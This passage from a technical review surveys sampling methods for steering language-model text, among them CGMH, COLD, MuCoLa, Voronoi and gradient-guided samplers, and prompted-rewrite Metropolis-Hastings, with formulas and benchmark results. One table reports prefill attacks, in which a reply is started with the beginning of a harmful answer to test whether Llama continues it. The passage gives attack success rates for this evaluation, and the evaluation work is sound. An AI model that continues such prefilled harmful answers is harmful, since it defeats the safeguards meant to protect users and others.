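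However, copying the question unchanged would have scored 30.5, so this measure rewards staying close to the source. The comparison therefore favours CGMH, because its outputs overlapped with their sources much more than those of a trained system with a known overlap (a BLEU score of 55 against 34).

Grammar correction often requires an insertion. CGMH corrected "In the world oil price very high right now" to "In the world, oil prices are very high right now". It scored 45.5 on a measure of grammar and fluency without training on any pairs of wrong and corrected sentences. An older translation-based system trained on 2.3 million pairs scored 44.9, while two neural systems trained on 720,000 pairs scored 52.8 and 54.0.

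These results show that the moves can produce useful sentences, but the results are poor evidence that CGMH samples from its target distribution. For keywords, Miao and colleagues kept the sentence with the lowest perplexity, and for paraphrases they kept the first sentence that differed enough from the source. For corrections, they took the 100th sample, but they had made the sampler reject moves to very improbable sentences more often than the acceptance rule requires.

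### Later samplers that insert and delete

Single insertions and deletions can get stuck for the same reason as single replacements. *Language Generation via Combinatorial Constraint Satisfaction* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of turning "Paris is located in France" into a question. If CGMH first deletes "is", the result is ungrammatical and further from being a question, and the acceptance ratio is about 6 in a trillion. Deleting "is" and inserting it before "Paris" in one proposal gives "Is Paris located in France?", which the sampler accepts.

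Their sampler picks three positions and lists every combination of inserting, deleting, replacing or keeping a word at each one. The list gives only the category of each new word, such as question word or auxiliary verb, which is enough to check the grammatical rules. The sampler strongly favours the combinations that break the fewest rules, uses BERT to fill in the words and proposes one of the resulting sentences. The proposal probability includes the chance of choosing those three positions.

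| Task | Met all constraints: CGMH | Met all constraints: Zhang and colleagues | Accepted: CGMH | Accepted: Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with keywords | 18% | 93% | 5.5% | 24.5% |
| Commands with keywords | 91% | 98% | 5.5% | 15.7% |
| Positive sentences with keywords | 96% | 97% | 6.7% | 11.1% |

The gain is large only for questions, where several words have to change together. CGMH ran for 300 one-word steps and the new sampler for 100 three-word steps, so both could try the same number of word changes. Their computation was not equal, however, because the new sampler has 512 combinations to consider at every step when there are three word categories.

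Nando Tezoh and colleagues apply one-token insertions and deletions to a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B. Their task is to find a readable question that would make the model give a particular answer. The energy is −log p(question) − log p(answer | question). Both probabilities come from a model that they fine-tuned on questions and answers and then froze. Of the proposed moves, 60 per cent replace one or two tokens, 20 per cent insert a token and 20 per cent delete one. A second model, trained to read backwards from the answer, generates the starting question.

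An AI judge preferred the sampler's question for 329 of 371 answers when compared with three optimisation methods that started from random tokens. When those methods started from the backward model's question, as the sampler did, the best of them came close to the sampler in fluency and the probability of the answer. Some of the sampler's questions were still ungrammatical, such as "was the and fought in ww1 together too?"

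The chains accepted only about 2 per cent of proposals. Nando Tezoh and colleagues attribute this to the chains starting in a region of high probability. Another likely cause is that the main version proposes each token using only the words before it, so the token may not fit the words after it.

### Energies of texts with different lengths

Once a chain can change the length of its text, the energy function is used to compare short texts with long ones. If the energy is −log p(x), each extra token usually raises it, so individual long texts are less probable than short ones. This doesn't by itself make the samples too short, because there are many more long texts than short ones.

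Suppose a model ends the text with probability 0.1 at every step and otherwise adds one of 100 equally likely words. Each extra word multiplies a text's probability by 0.009. The empty text is the most probable single text, at 10 per cent, but the average text has nine words because there are so many longer texts. If we double the energy to favour probable texts, the number of longer texts no longer makes up for their lower individual probabilities, and 99 per cent of samples are empty.

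Searching for the most probable text is also biased towards short outputs. In translation, *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* (2019) found that a model normalised at each token produced translations 92 per cent as long as the reference, compared with 96 per cent for a model normalised over whole sentences. The paper links the difference to the second model being less likely to end a sentence too soon.

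The energy also has to include the probability of ending the text. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines this as the probability that the text is complete, given that the model has written this much. If a model ends the text with probability 0.4 after "The lake is cold." but 0.0001 after "The lake is", the end term adds 8.3 more to the energy of the fragment than to that of the full sentence. Without this term, a sampler could delete the end of a sentence with little or no increase in energy.

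Some models may never end a text. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* describes one that at each step writes a with probability 0.7, writes b with probability 0.2 or stops with probability 0.1. Once it has written b, it never stops, so its finite texts have a total probability of only 1/3. The missing probability doesn't affect Metropolis-Hastings, because it only changes the normalising constant, which cancels. An infinite normalising constant is a problem, however, because the chain then has no long-run distribution and may drift towards ever longer texts.

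Raw BERT scores can favour long texts. Mireshghallah and colleagues' samples had an average E_raw of −160 at 12 tokens, −271 at 20 and −692 at 50, so each extra token lowered the energy by about 14. If a typical insertion did the same, it would multiply the text's weight by about a million, and a sampler that could insert words would keep adding them. The size of this effect is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every logit would leave BERT's predictions unchanged but lower the energy by another 5 per token.

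Other energy terms need changes too. With the Hamming distance, inserting a word at the start can make every later word count as changed. An edit distance, which counts insertions and deletions, avoids this. A term that rewards topic words favours longer texts because they have room for more topic words.

### Length normalisation and length priors

A common correction is to divide the energy by the number of tokens. This is reasonable for ranking a few finished texts, and Miao and colleagues did something similar when they selected sentences by perplexity. The divided energy works badly as a sampling target because dividing also shrinks the differences between texts of the same length. If one 20-token text has an energy 7 higher than another, it is normally about 1,100 times less probable. Dividing by 20 reduces the difference to 0.35, so the worse text is only about 1.4 times less probable.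 There are far more bad texts than good ones, so most samples would be bad.

A bonus for each token leaves comparisons between texts of the same length unchanged, but its size is hard to set. In the 100-word example, lowering the energy by 0.05 per word raises the average length from 9 to about 18. At about 0.105 per word, the normalising constant becomes infinite.

Wang and Ou instead specify how often each length should occur. Their model gives a text x of length n the probability

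p(n, x) = π_n · exp(−E(x)) / Z_n,

where π_n is the chosen probability of that length, called a length prior, and Z_n is the normalising constant for texts of length n alone. They take π_n from the lengths of real sentences. Adding 5 to every logit now has no effect, because it changes exp(−E(x)) and Z_n by the same factor.

The disadvantage is that Z_n no longer cancels when the length changes, so the acceptance ratio for an insertion needs the extra factor π_(n+1) · Z_n / (π_n · Z_(n+1)). Wang and Ou estimate the ratios of these constants while training the model. After drawing each batch of texts, they raise the estimate of Z_n for lengths that occur too often, which makes those lengths less probable in the next batch. *Exploring Energy-based Language Models with Different Architectures and Training Methods* (2023) describes the length probabilities as a way to control sampling across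 lengths.

*Learning neural trans-dimensional random field language models with noise-contrastive estimation* (2017) multiplies a length prior by an existing language model's probability and a learned correction. A classifier could replace the correction to steer a frozen model, but the length prior would make the target differ from the Bayesian posterior. For example, if complaints are usually longer than praise, texts from the posterior for negative reviews are longer on average than texts from the original model. A length prior taken from all reviews would remove that difference.

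## Proposals guided by gradients

BERT can be used to propose plausible replacements for a word in the middle of a text. An autoregressive model is less suited to this because it predicts a word only from the text before it, without accounting for what follows. Trying every replacement would be far too slow, since with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a 20-token text has about a million neighbours that differ in one token, and each needs its own run of the model. The gradient of the energy gives a rough estimate of all their energies at once.

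### Estimating every replacement at once

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. The gradient states how fast the energy changes as each of these numbers changes. One forward run and one backward run through the network give the gradient for every position. If g is the gradient at one position and e(w) is the embedding of word w, replacing w with w′ changes the energy by approximately

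E(x′) − E(x) ≈ g · (e(w′) − e(w))

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the gradient of the energy at the word "bad" were (2, −1). If "great" differs from "bad" by (−1, 0.5), the estimated change in energy is −2 − 0.5 = −2.5, so "great" appears to be an improvement. If "awful" differs by (0.2, 0.1), the estimate is +0.3. Each further word takes only a dot product with the same gradient. But the estimate is linear, so it becomes unreliable for words whose embeddings are far from that of the current word.

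Langevin dynamics is an older way of using gradients to sample continuous quantities. It repeats the update

x′ = x − (α/2) · ∇E(x) + √α · ξ,

where ∇E(x) is the gradient, α is the step size and ξ is random noise from a normal distribution. The gradient term moves x towards lower energy, and the noise stops it from settling at the minimum. For a smooth energy and small steps, the points it visits approximately follow exp(−E)/Z. The size of the error depends on α. If E(x) = x²/2, the target has a variance of 1, but the process settles at a variance of 1/(1 − α/4), which is 1.03 for α = 0.1 and 1.33 for α = 1. A Metropolis-Hastings acceptance step would remove this error.

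Words are discrete, however, so the point halfway between the embeddings of "bad" and "great" is not a word. The network still returns an energy for that point, but a low energy there does not mean that any real sentence nearby is good.

### COLD: moving the logits

*COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) gives each position one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The logits at each position define a mixture of tokens, and the language model takes the weighted average of their embeddings as input. COLD runs Langevin dynamics on the logits of all positions together for 2,000 steps, reducing the noise in stages from 1 to 0.01.

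Every term in the energy must have a gradient. The fluency term compares the mixture at each position with the model's prediction from the mixtures before it. A second term raises the probability of a fixed text that follows, and a third rewards overlap with keywords or a reference sentence.

COLD then turns the mixtures into words, working from left to right. At each position, the language model lists its most likely next tokens and COLD picks the one with the largest logit, because picking the largest logit from the whole vocabulary can produce clumsy text. The length is fixed in advance, so the text can stop in the middle of a sentence. If it does, the language model completes the sentence by repeatedly adding its most likely next token.

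The tests used GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. When COLD wrote a sentence linking the beginning and end of a story, raters scored the result 2.96 out of 5 for coherence. An earlier gradient method, DeLorean, scored 2.87, and a baseline that ignored the ending scored 2.70. For sentences built from keywords, COLD included 94.5 per cent of the required words, compared with 91.0 per cent for NeuroLogic, a left-to-right search designed for this task, but raters found COLD less fluent, giving it 2.07 out of 3 and NeuroLogic 2.53.

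Qin and colleagues also compared COLD with Mix and Match on rewriting a story's ending to fit a changed premise. Mix and Match scored higher for keeping edits small (85 against 57) but lower for coherence with the new premise (65 against 73). Qin and colleagues think its chain got stuck near the original ending. That fits the barriers a sampler faces when it changes one token at a time, but the two systems also used different energies, and an energy that gave too much weight to closeness to the original would have the same effect. COLD took 22.7 seconds per sample with a GPT-2 of 355 million parameters, while Mix and Match took 33.5 seconds with a BERT of similar size.

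### MuCoLa: moving the embeddings

*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduced MuCoLa, which applies the Langevin step to the embeddings and then replaces each resulting vector with the nearest word embedding. In the paper's early experiments without this projection, most low-energy results were garbled text.

Embeddings also need much less memory than logits. GPT-2 Large uses 1,280 numbers for an embedding but about 50,000 for a set of logits. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the embedding version could handle up to 500 tokens with constraints, while a logit version ran out of memory beyond 20 tokens even without constraints.

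MuCoLa replaces fixed weights with thresholds. A user might require the classifier's probability of toxicity to be below 0.01. The sampler raises the constraint's weight while the text violates the constraint and lowers the weight towards zero once the text complies. The energy then approaches −log p(x), so the intended target distribution resembles the one for a hard constraint.

On the toxicity test that Liu and colleagues used for DExperts, MuCoLa produced at least one toxic continuation for 8.8 per cent of prompts, compared with 11.8 per cent for DExperts. MuCoLa's perplexity was 29.9, closer to that of unguided text than DExperts' 38.2. On the keyword task with GPT2-XL, MuCoLa reached 99.7 per cent coverage, and raters gave it 2.29 for fluency, better than COLD but below NeuroLogic.

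For positive sentiment in 20-token texts, a version of MuCoLa with two classifiers succeeded 96 per cent of the time, about the same as DExperts. Its perplexity was 28.9, lower than the 38.6 of unguided text, but a sampler can lower perplexity by favouring repetitive phrases, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean better text. At 50 tokens, many of MuCoLa's texts ended in repetition. Kumar and colleagues explain that language models often give repetition a high probability, and that their method looks for probable text. The noise schedule probably adds to the repetition, because MuCoLa reduces the noise towards zero, which has the same effect as annealing.

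MuCoLa takes up to 250 steps and is 15 to 20 times slower than ordinary generation. It also needs the output length in advance and a classifier that reads the same embeddings as the language model, so Kumar and colleagues had to retrain RoBERTa to accept GPT-2's embeddings. Mix and Match is less restricted because it can use any program that returns a score. Computing gradients also requires access to the model's weights, so these methods can't steer a model through an interface that returns only text or probabilities.

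### Structured Voronoi Sampling: giving every word a region

Amini, Du and Cotterell (2023), in *Structured Voronoi Sampling*, divide the embedding space into Voronoi cells. Each word's cell contains all the points closer to that word's embedding than to any other's. They spread the word's probability over its cell, so the sampler can move continuously and every point it visits corresponds to one word rather than a meaningless mixture of words.

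The sampler uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current point as a particle moving over a landscape whose height is the energy. It gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for several small steps, and accepts or rejects its final position. Langevin dynamics is the special case with one step. The height jumps at the border between two cells. The particle crosses and slows down if the square of its speed across the border is more than twice the jump; otherwise, it bounces back. Both outcomes conserve the particle's total energy, which keeps the acceptance rate high.

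To give each word the correct total probability, the density inside its cell must account for the cell's size. Size here is the integral of a normal distribution over the cell. Calculating that integral requires too much computation in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so Amini and colleagues assume that all the integrals are equal. If they aren't, words with larger cells appear too often.

Structured Voronoi Sampling needs shared embeddings too, and its experiments used sentences of 20 tokens. On the task of generating restaurant reviews about a given type of food, it succeeded 92 per cent of the time. Plain Langevin dynamics on the same Voronoi cells reached 91 per cent and MuCoLa 58 per cent, so the Hamiltonian motion contributed little to the improvement over MuCoLa.

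### Why these samplers miss their target

*Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024) shows that none of the three is a faithful sampler for real language models.

COLD's problem comes from the spacing of words. Suppose "water" and "beer" are equally probable, but "beer" has close neighbours such as "booze" and "hooch". The continuous sampler visits the areas around both words equally often, but many points near "beer" round to one of its neighbours. "Beer" therefore appears less often than "water".

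MuCoLa uses only the gradient of the energy at the current words, not the energy itself. For example, two words might lie at −1 and +1 on an energy curve that is flat at both points. Each word should appear half the time if their energies are equal, but the first should appear 99.3 per cent of the time if the second word's energy is higher by 5. MuCoLa behaves the same way in both cases, so it can sample correctly in at most one of them.

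An acceptance step can't correct MuCoLa in practice because it requires the probability of proposing each text, which is the probability that the noisy step lands in the corresponding Voronoi cells. Computing this involves the same kind of integral that Structured Voronoi Sampling leaves out. The approximate methods that Du and colleagues tried barely worked beyond 100 dimensions, and GPT-2's embeddings have around 1,000.

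They also measured the errors in a model small enough to solve exactly. It has five tokens in a ring, each either −1 or +1, and its energy is

E(x) = −0.42 · (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁).

Neighbouring tokens therefore tend to match. Of the 32 possible texts, the two that repeat a single token have a combined probability of 33 per cent. A simplified version of COLD ended up far from the correct distribution. MuCoLa came close at some step sizes but never matched it exactly. Structured Voronoi Sampling was exact and converged fastest, because two symmetric cells have equal size. This example is evidence against only COLD and MuCoLa, since the case against Structured Voronoi Sampling depends on the unequal cells of a real vocabulary.

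### Proposals that stay on real words

Du and colleagues avoid the integral by choosing directly among words. Their first sampler, p-NCG, proposes a text x′ with probability

q(x′ | x) ∝ exp(−½ ∇E(x) · (x′ − x) − ‖x′ − x‖ₚᵖ / (2α)),

where x and x′ now stand for the embeddings of the two texts. The first term favours words that the gradient predicts will lower the energy. The second penalises distant words, for which that prediction is unreliable. It adds up the differences between the embeddings, each raised to the power p. The usual choice of p = 2 let a few large differences dominate and led to many rejections, so the experiments used p = 1.

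The formula splits into a separate factor for each position, so the sampler can draw all the new words in parallel and easily compute the probability of the proposal and its reverse. *Discrete-Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Langevin-Inspired Proposals* (2026) uses a similar position-by-position proposal in discrete diffusion models.

The factor of ½ helps keep the acceptance rate high. If the gradient correctly predicts the energy change ΔE in both directions, the forward proposal contains exp(−ΔE/2) and the reverse proposal contains exp(ΔE/2), so their ratio cancels the exp(−ΔE) in the acceptance rule. Only the ratio of the two proposals' normalising factors remains, and this is often close to 1 for small steps. The sampler needs the gradient at the proposed text to compute the reverse probability, so every new proposal requires a forward and a backward pass.

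p-NCG can change many words at once, but it chooses them independently, so it has the same weakness as masking several words at once. Du and colleagues found that p-NCG changed several positions at once while the text was random. Once a sentence had formed, p-NCG proposed at most one change at a time, and about 15 per cent of its proposals changed nothing.

Their second sampler, GwL (Gibbs with Langevin), picks one position and always proposes a different word there. It approximates Gibbs sampling, so it uses the whole predicted energy change instead of half:

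q(w′ | x) ∝ exp(−g · (e(w′) − e(w)) − ‖e(w′) − e(w)‖ₚᵖ / α).

A hybrid starts with p-NCG and switches to GwL once the text starts to settle. Both samplers use the acceptance step and keep the length fixed.

### Why smaller steps do not replace the acceptance step

With continuous Langevin dynamics, one can reduce the error by taking smaller steps. This also works for p-NCG without the acceptance step if the energy is quadratic, as in the ring example. Du and colleagues prove that its long-run distribution approaches the target as α approaches zero. But they also prove that the number of steps needed to get within a total variation distance ε of that long-run distribution is at least

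(c₁/Z · exp(c₂/(2α)) − 1) · log(1/(2ε)),

where c₁, c₂ and Z are positive constants that depend on the target.

The reason is that words are a minimum distance apart, so a text sampler can't move a tiny amount as a continuous sampler can. It must either jump to another word or stay where it is. In the ring example, the words are 2 apart, so for p = 1 the distance penalty multiplies the weight of each change by exp(−1/α), which is about 1 in 150 for α = 0.2 and 1 in 22,000 for α = 0.1. The theorem doesn't cover real language models or samplers with the acceptance step, but it explains why tiny steps are a poor substitute for that step.

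### The restaurant and sentiment tests

Du and colleagues tested their samplers on the same restaurant task, using a small GPT-2 that they fine-tuned on restaurant reviews and then froze for steering. Their preprint reports 20 sentences of 20 tokens for each of seven food types, but the published appendix gives a length of 15 tokens. For the sentiment task, they used GPT-2 Large without fine-tuning. They used a separate classifier to measure success in both tasks.

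| Method | Food type: success | Food type: perplexity | Sentiment: success | Sentiment: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided GPT-2 | 0.12 | 5.1 | 0.55 | 21.3 |
| FUDGE | 0.30 | 5.6 | 0.57 | 24.3 |
| MuCoLa | 0.58 | 33.1 | 0.66 | 85.7 |
| Langevin on Voronoi cells | 0.91 | 14.3 | 0.82 | 26.8 |
| Structured Voronoi Sampling | 0.92 | 13.9 | 0.84 | 32.7 |
| p-NCG | 0.96 | 6.8 | 0.92 | 39.0 |
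| p-NCG, then GwL | 0.99 | 5.2 | 0.96 | 23.6 |

The hybrid had the highest success rate in both tasks, with perplexity close to that of unguided text. But it took a lot of computation, with 4,000 steps per chain for restaurant reviews and 10,000 for sentiment. Ordinary generation of a 15-token text takes only about 15 runs of the model.

It is less clear that faithfulness caused the gain. Langevin dynamics on Voronoi cells is also unfaithful, yet it beat MuCoLa by 33 percentage points on food type, far more than the hybrid's lead over Structured Voronoi Sampling. p-NCG and the hybrid have the same target, so their samples should have similar perplexity if both have converged. On sentiment, their perplexities were 39.0 and 23.6, which suggests that at least one had not converged. How quickly each sampler finds good text therefore matters here, whatever its long-run distribution.

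The comparison also has practical weaknesses. The results for unguided GPT-2 and the four earlier methods match those that Amini and colleagues published for 120 sentences of 20 tokens. Du and colleagues probably reused them, so differences in length or set-up may explain part of the gap. Du and colleagues also chose the step sizes that gave the highest success rate. The step size affects only the speed of a faithful sampler, but it can also change the long-run distribution of an unfaithful one. The comparison doesn't include a version of p-NCG without the acceptance step, which would have been a better control.

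Better evidence comes from a test without a classifier, where GPT-2 itself can supply exact samples. The average energy of 20-token texts from p-NCG and GwL quickly reached that of 2,000 exact samples. MuCoLa's average fell at first but then levelled off above the exact samples' average. This shows that MuCoLa's samples are biased, but not how much the bias harms steered text.

The hybrid also did well at filling in text around fixed words. In one example, the fourth, seventh and tenth tokens had to be "shown", "could" and "far". Over 43 such constraints, its texts had a perplexity of 55, compared with 77 for Structured Voronoi Sampling, 95 for MuCoLa and 57 for the human sentences from which the constraints came.

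### Gradient methods in 2025 and 2026

Later methods still use the gradient to suggest words, but an autoregressive model writes the text. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2025) starts with an ordinary draft. For each position, it uses the classifier's gradient to draw a "bias token" that should improve the classifier's score. The language model then rewrites the text from left to right, with a penalty on any token whose embedding is far from that of the bias token at that position. After several rounds, the method returns the draft that best satisfies the constraint.

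This method is a search rather than a faithful sampler, because it has no acceptance step, the language model always takes the highest-scoring token, and the method keeps only the best draft. But it is faster, because the gradient passes only through the classifier. It generated 23.2 tokens per second, compared with 9.5 for BOLT, a 2023 method that adjusts continuous biases and must send gradients back through the language model's whole generation process.

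In the positive sentiment test, an outside classifier gave the new method's texts an average probability of 0.975 of being positive, compared with 0.878 for BOLT, 0.899 for MuCoLa and 0.670 for COLD. Its perplexity was 11.8, slightly worse than BOLT's 9.9 but much better than MuCoLa's 34.8. In the keyword test, perplexity was 23 for the new method, 242 for COLD and 475 for MuCoLa. MuCoLa's perplexity was 23.5 on Kumar and colleagues' own keyword task, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the task and settings.

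Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, apply gradients to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a reward model of the same size. Their method intervenes only where the language model is very uncertain about the next token. The reward model's gradient selects one token to insert, and the language model continues until the next uncertain point. The method tries several versions of each segment and keeps the one with the highest reward. (The printed formula would select the token predicted to lower the reward most, so its sign appears to be a misprint.)

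| Method, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Helpfulness (AI judge) | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 8.03 | 44.1% | 54.0% |
| SEA | 7.34 | 49.9% | 42.2% |
| Best-of-64 | 8.67 | 52.5% | 34.3% |
| Lin and Zhang | 8.75 | 54.0% | 26.2% |

In the attacks, the model's reply is started with the beginning of a harmful answer to test whether the model continues it. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the method took 367 minutes, compared with 1,293 for best-of-64. With short replies on the helpfulness test, it was slower, taking 252 minutes compared with 201.

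SEA (2025) is closer to COLD because it runs Langevin dynamics on the model's logits. It improved reasoning with the 8-billion-parameter model but made replies less helpful. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a weaker reward model, it lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy from 39.5 to 30.7 per cent. Lin and Zhang attribute its poor results to direct updates to the logits, which they say produce incoherent text.

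They also tested which parts of their method mattered. Removing the gradients, which leaves a segment-by-segment version of best-of-N, raised the share of successful attacks from 26 to 38 per cent but lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy only from 54.0 to 52.9 per cent. Drawing the inserted token at random from the gradient-based probabilities, instead of taking the most probable one, lowered accuracy on the science questions in ARC-Challenge from 95 to 89 per cent. The random draws often inserted tokens that didn't fit the text.

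## Rewriting the whole text with a prompted language model

Gradient methods need access to a model's weights, and most keep the length of the text fixed. A sampler can instead get proposals by prompting an instruction-following language model to rewrite the current text, then accept or reject each rewrite. Jarad Forristal and colleagues built such a sampler in *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (December 2023). They call it a block sampler because one step can change many tokens.

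The rewrites come from Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model that Google trained to follow instructions. The prompt contains one example of a modern sentence with its Shakespearean version, the current text, and the instruction to rewrite it "in the style of William Shakespeare". An exact version of the sampler would repeat these steps:

1. Put the current text x into the prompt and let Flan-T5-XXL write a new text x′. The product of the probabilities of the tokens it draws is q(x′ | x).
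2. Put x′ into the prompt instead and compute the probability that the model would write x. This is the reverse probability, q(x | x′).
3. Compute the energy of x′.
4. Accept x′ with probability min(1, exp(E(x) − E(x′)) · q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x)). Otherwise keep x.

A single step can turn "How are you?" into "How art thou?" without passing through "How art you?". The new text can also be longer or shorter than the old one. The acceptance rule needs no extra factors for insertions and deletions, because q already covers texts of every length.

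Flan-T5-XXL also sees the whole text while rewriting it, so it can copy a name to a new position. When Mix and Match masks a name, BERT is unlikely to predict it again, so the sampler rarely restructures a sentence. Flan-T5-XXL's rewrites depended on the format of the prompt, including the word "rewrite" and the order of the parts, but changing the example or adding more made little difference.

### Why the sampler needs the reverse probability

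A prompt that asks for Shakespearean English makes the proposals one-sided. Suppose "How are you?" and "How art thou?" have the same energy, but the model turns the first into the second 30 per cent of the time and the second into the first only once in 1,000 attempts. A sampler that compared only energies would always accept both moves, so it would spend 99.7 per cent of its time at "How art thou?" because of the prompt. The Metropolis-Hastings rule accepts the move to "How art thou?" only once in 300 proposals, which makes the two moves equally frequent.

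The exact rule therefore cancels the prompt's bias toward Shakespearean text unless the energy is also lower for such text. In this example, the sampler is certain to accept "How art thou?" only if its energy is lower than the current text's by at least log 300, or 5.7. Forristal and colleagues used an energy with two terms, a style classifier with a weight of 20 and a BertScore measure of similarity to the source text with a weight of 120. A difference of 5.7 is small for this energy, since raising the classifier's probability from 0.05 to 0.95 lowers it by 59.

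Computing the reverse probability takes less time than writing a new text, because the old text is known and the model can score all its tokens in one run. But it requires token probabilities, and many commercial models return only text, which is why much of the later work leaves this factor out.

### The altered acceptance rule

Flan-T5-XXL often returned its input unchanged, which leaves the chain where it is. To make real changes more likely, Forristal and colleagues replaced the reverse probability q(x | x′) with q(x | x), the probability of copying the current text:

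min(1, exp(E(x) − E(x′)) · q(x | x) / q(x′ | x))

They describe this rule as an approximation that worked well in their experiments. The rule no longer guarantees the right long-run distribution. For example, suppose two texts, A and B, have equal target probability. From A, the model returns A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. From B, it returns each text with probability 0.5.

| | Exact rule | Altered rule |
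|---|---|---|
| Acceptance probability, A to B | min(1, 0.5/0.1) = 1 | min(1, 0.9/0.1) = 1 |
| Chance of moving from A to B in one step | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Acceptance probability, B to A | min(1, 0.1/0.5) = 0.2 | min(1, 0.5/0.5) = 1 |
| Chance of moving from B to A in one step | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Long-run share of time at A | 1/2 | 5/6 |

The altered rule accepts every proposal here, so the chain visits each text as often as Flan-T5-XXL would if it kept rewriting its own output without the energy. It also favours A, the text the model copies most often. The chain leaves A no faster than under the exact rule, and a longer run would not remove the bias.

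The effect can be much larger with real sentences, because any particular rewrite of 20 tokens has a tiny probability. Suppose it is 10⁻⁸ and the model copies its input half the time. The altered rule then always accepts the rewrite if its energy is at most 17.7 higher. With a classifier weight of 20, the probability of the wanted style could fall from 0.95 to 0.4. The exact rule would compare 10⁻⁸ with the reverse probability, which is usually also tiny.

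The sampler can handle copies exactly by discarding them and drawing again until the text differs. This changes the proposal probability to q(x′ | x) / (1 − q(x | x)), and using the corrected probability in both directions preserves the target distribution. The correction requires one more scoring run to compute the probability that the model would copy x′.

Forristal and colleagues also departed from sampling by running ten chains from the same source text and keeping the result with the lowest energy. Even if all ten results were exact samples, the one kept would fall in the lowest-energy tenth of the target distribution 65 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a single sample. The method is therefore closer to a search for the lowest-energy text than to sampling.

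Fluency also depends on the proposals, because the energy has no fluency term. Nearly everything Flan-T5-XXL wrote was already fluent, so the term was left out. But the long-run distribution of an exact sampler doesn't depend on its proposals, so a long exact run would not guarantee fluent text. The energy also has no term that makes texts steadily less probable as they get longer, so its normalising constant is finite only if the text has a maximum length. In practice, the chains were short and the model kept the text readable.

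### The test with LLaMA-7B

In the comparison with exact paraphrases from LLaMA-7B described earlier, Forristal and colleagues ran 100 chains with each sampler and used the last text of each chain. The block sampler's average energy was closer to that of the exact samples than Mix and Match's was, although it evaluated the target only 10 times per sample, compared with 130 for Mix and Match.

This count leaves out the computation needed to generate the proposals. For every rewrite, Flan-T5-XXL, a larger model than LLaMA-7B, writes a sentence one token at a time, while a BERT proposal takes a single run of a much smaller model. The total reduction in computation is therefore less than thirteenfold.

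Part of the gap may also exist because Mix and Match can't change the length of its text, whereas the block sampler can use LLaMA paraphrases of different lengths. That part might remain however long the one-token chains ran. The experiment also doesn't compare these results with Flan-T5-XXL rewriting the sentence without an acceptance step, and those unfiltered paraphrases may already have had energies close to LLaMA's.

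### Four directions of style transfer

The main experiments changed the style of sentences in four directions, with 100 test sentences for Shakespeare and 300 for formality. Each output is scored by its similarity to a human-written version, but gets zero if one classifier labels its style as wrong or another labels it as not fluent. These scores are then averaged. An important baseline, sample-and-rerank, prompted Flan-T5-XXL for independent rewrites of the source and kept the one with the lowest energy.

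| Direction | Mix and Match | Sample-and-rerank | Block sampler | Rewrites per sentence, rerank | Rewrites per sentence, block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern to Shakespearean | 0.051 | 0.245 | 0.286 | 10 | 200 |
| Shakespearean to modern | 0.151 | 0.329 | 0.320 | 10 | 200 |
| Informal to formal | 0.032 | 0.408 | 0.504 | 100 | 100 |
| Formal to informal | 0.266 | 0.385 | 0.382 | 100 | 100 |

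The block sampler beat Mix and Match in every direction. Much of the difference came from sentences that Mix and Match failed to convert. Mix and Match reached the Shakespearean style 24 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the block sampler.

The results against sample-and-rerank are mixed. The baseline scored slightly higher in two directions, but the differences are too small to show that it is better. On Shakespeare it did so with 10 rewrites, while the block sampler used 200, from ten chains of 20 steps. The block sampler's lead when writing Shakespearean text was statistically significant, but some or all of it may come from the additional rewrites.

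The best evidence for the chain comes from turning informal sentences into formal ones, because the block sampler and independent rewriting both used 100 rewrites. The block sampler reached the formal style 91 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for independent rewriting, and its sentences were more similar to the human versions (0.60 compared with 0.51). A likely reason is that each step can build on an earlier improvement, while independent rewrites all start from the source. This would matter most for styles that the model seldom produces on the first attempt.

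The experiment doesn't show whether the acceptance rule caused this gain. Accepting every rewrite, or only those that lower the energy, would also let the model build on its earlier output, but Forristal and colleagues tested neither.

The comparison with systems trained for style transfer is less fair, because the classifier that measured style was also part of the block sampler's energy. UNMT, a translation system trained on unpaired sentences, scored 0.261 when writing Shakespearean text. It didn't use that classifier to select its output, so the block sampler's small lead may partly come from being scored by the same classifier that guided it.

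The model also rewrote some lines freely. "My wits faints" became "I feel like my wits are fading off into the sunset". For "A challenge, on my life", the human version was "I bet it's a challenge", but the block sampler wrote "A challenge? I'd like a challenge on my life", which is modern and fluent but loses the meaning. Forristal and colleagues note that the method depends on accurate energies and on a target style that a prompt can describe.

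### What happens when the reverse probability is missing

Later samplers often accept a prompted rewrite on its score alone, with probability min(1, exp(E(x) − E(x′))). The effect is easy to describe if the proposals are reversible, meaning that even without an acceptance step they satisfy detailed balance for some distribution μ:

μ(x) · q(x′ | x) = μ(x′) · q(x | x′)

The chain's long-run distribution is then proportional to μ(x) · exp(−E(x)), so the prompted model becomes an extra expert in the product, with a weight that nobody chose. In the two-text example, μ is 5/6 for A and 1/6 for B, so leaving out the proposal probabilities produces the same bias as the altered rule. The extra expert may be useful if it favours fluent text, but it changes the target distribution.

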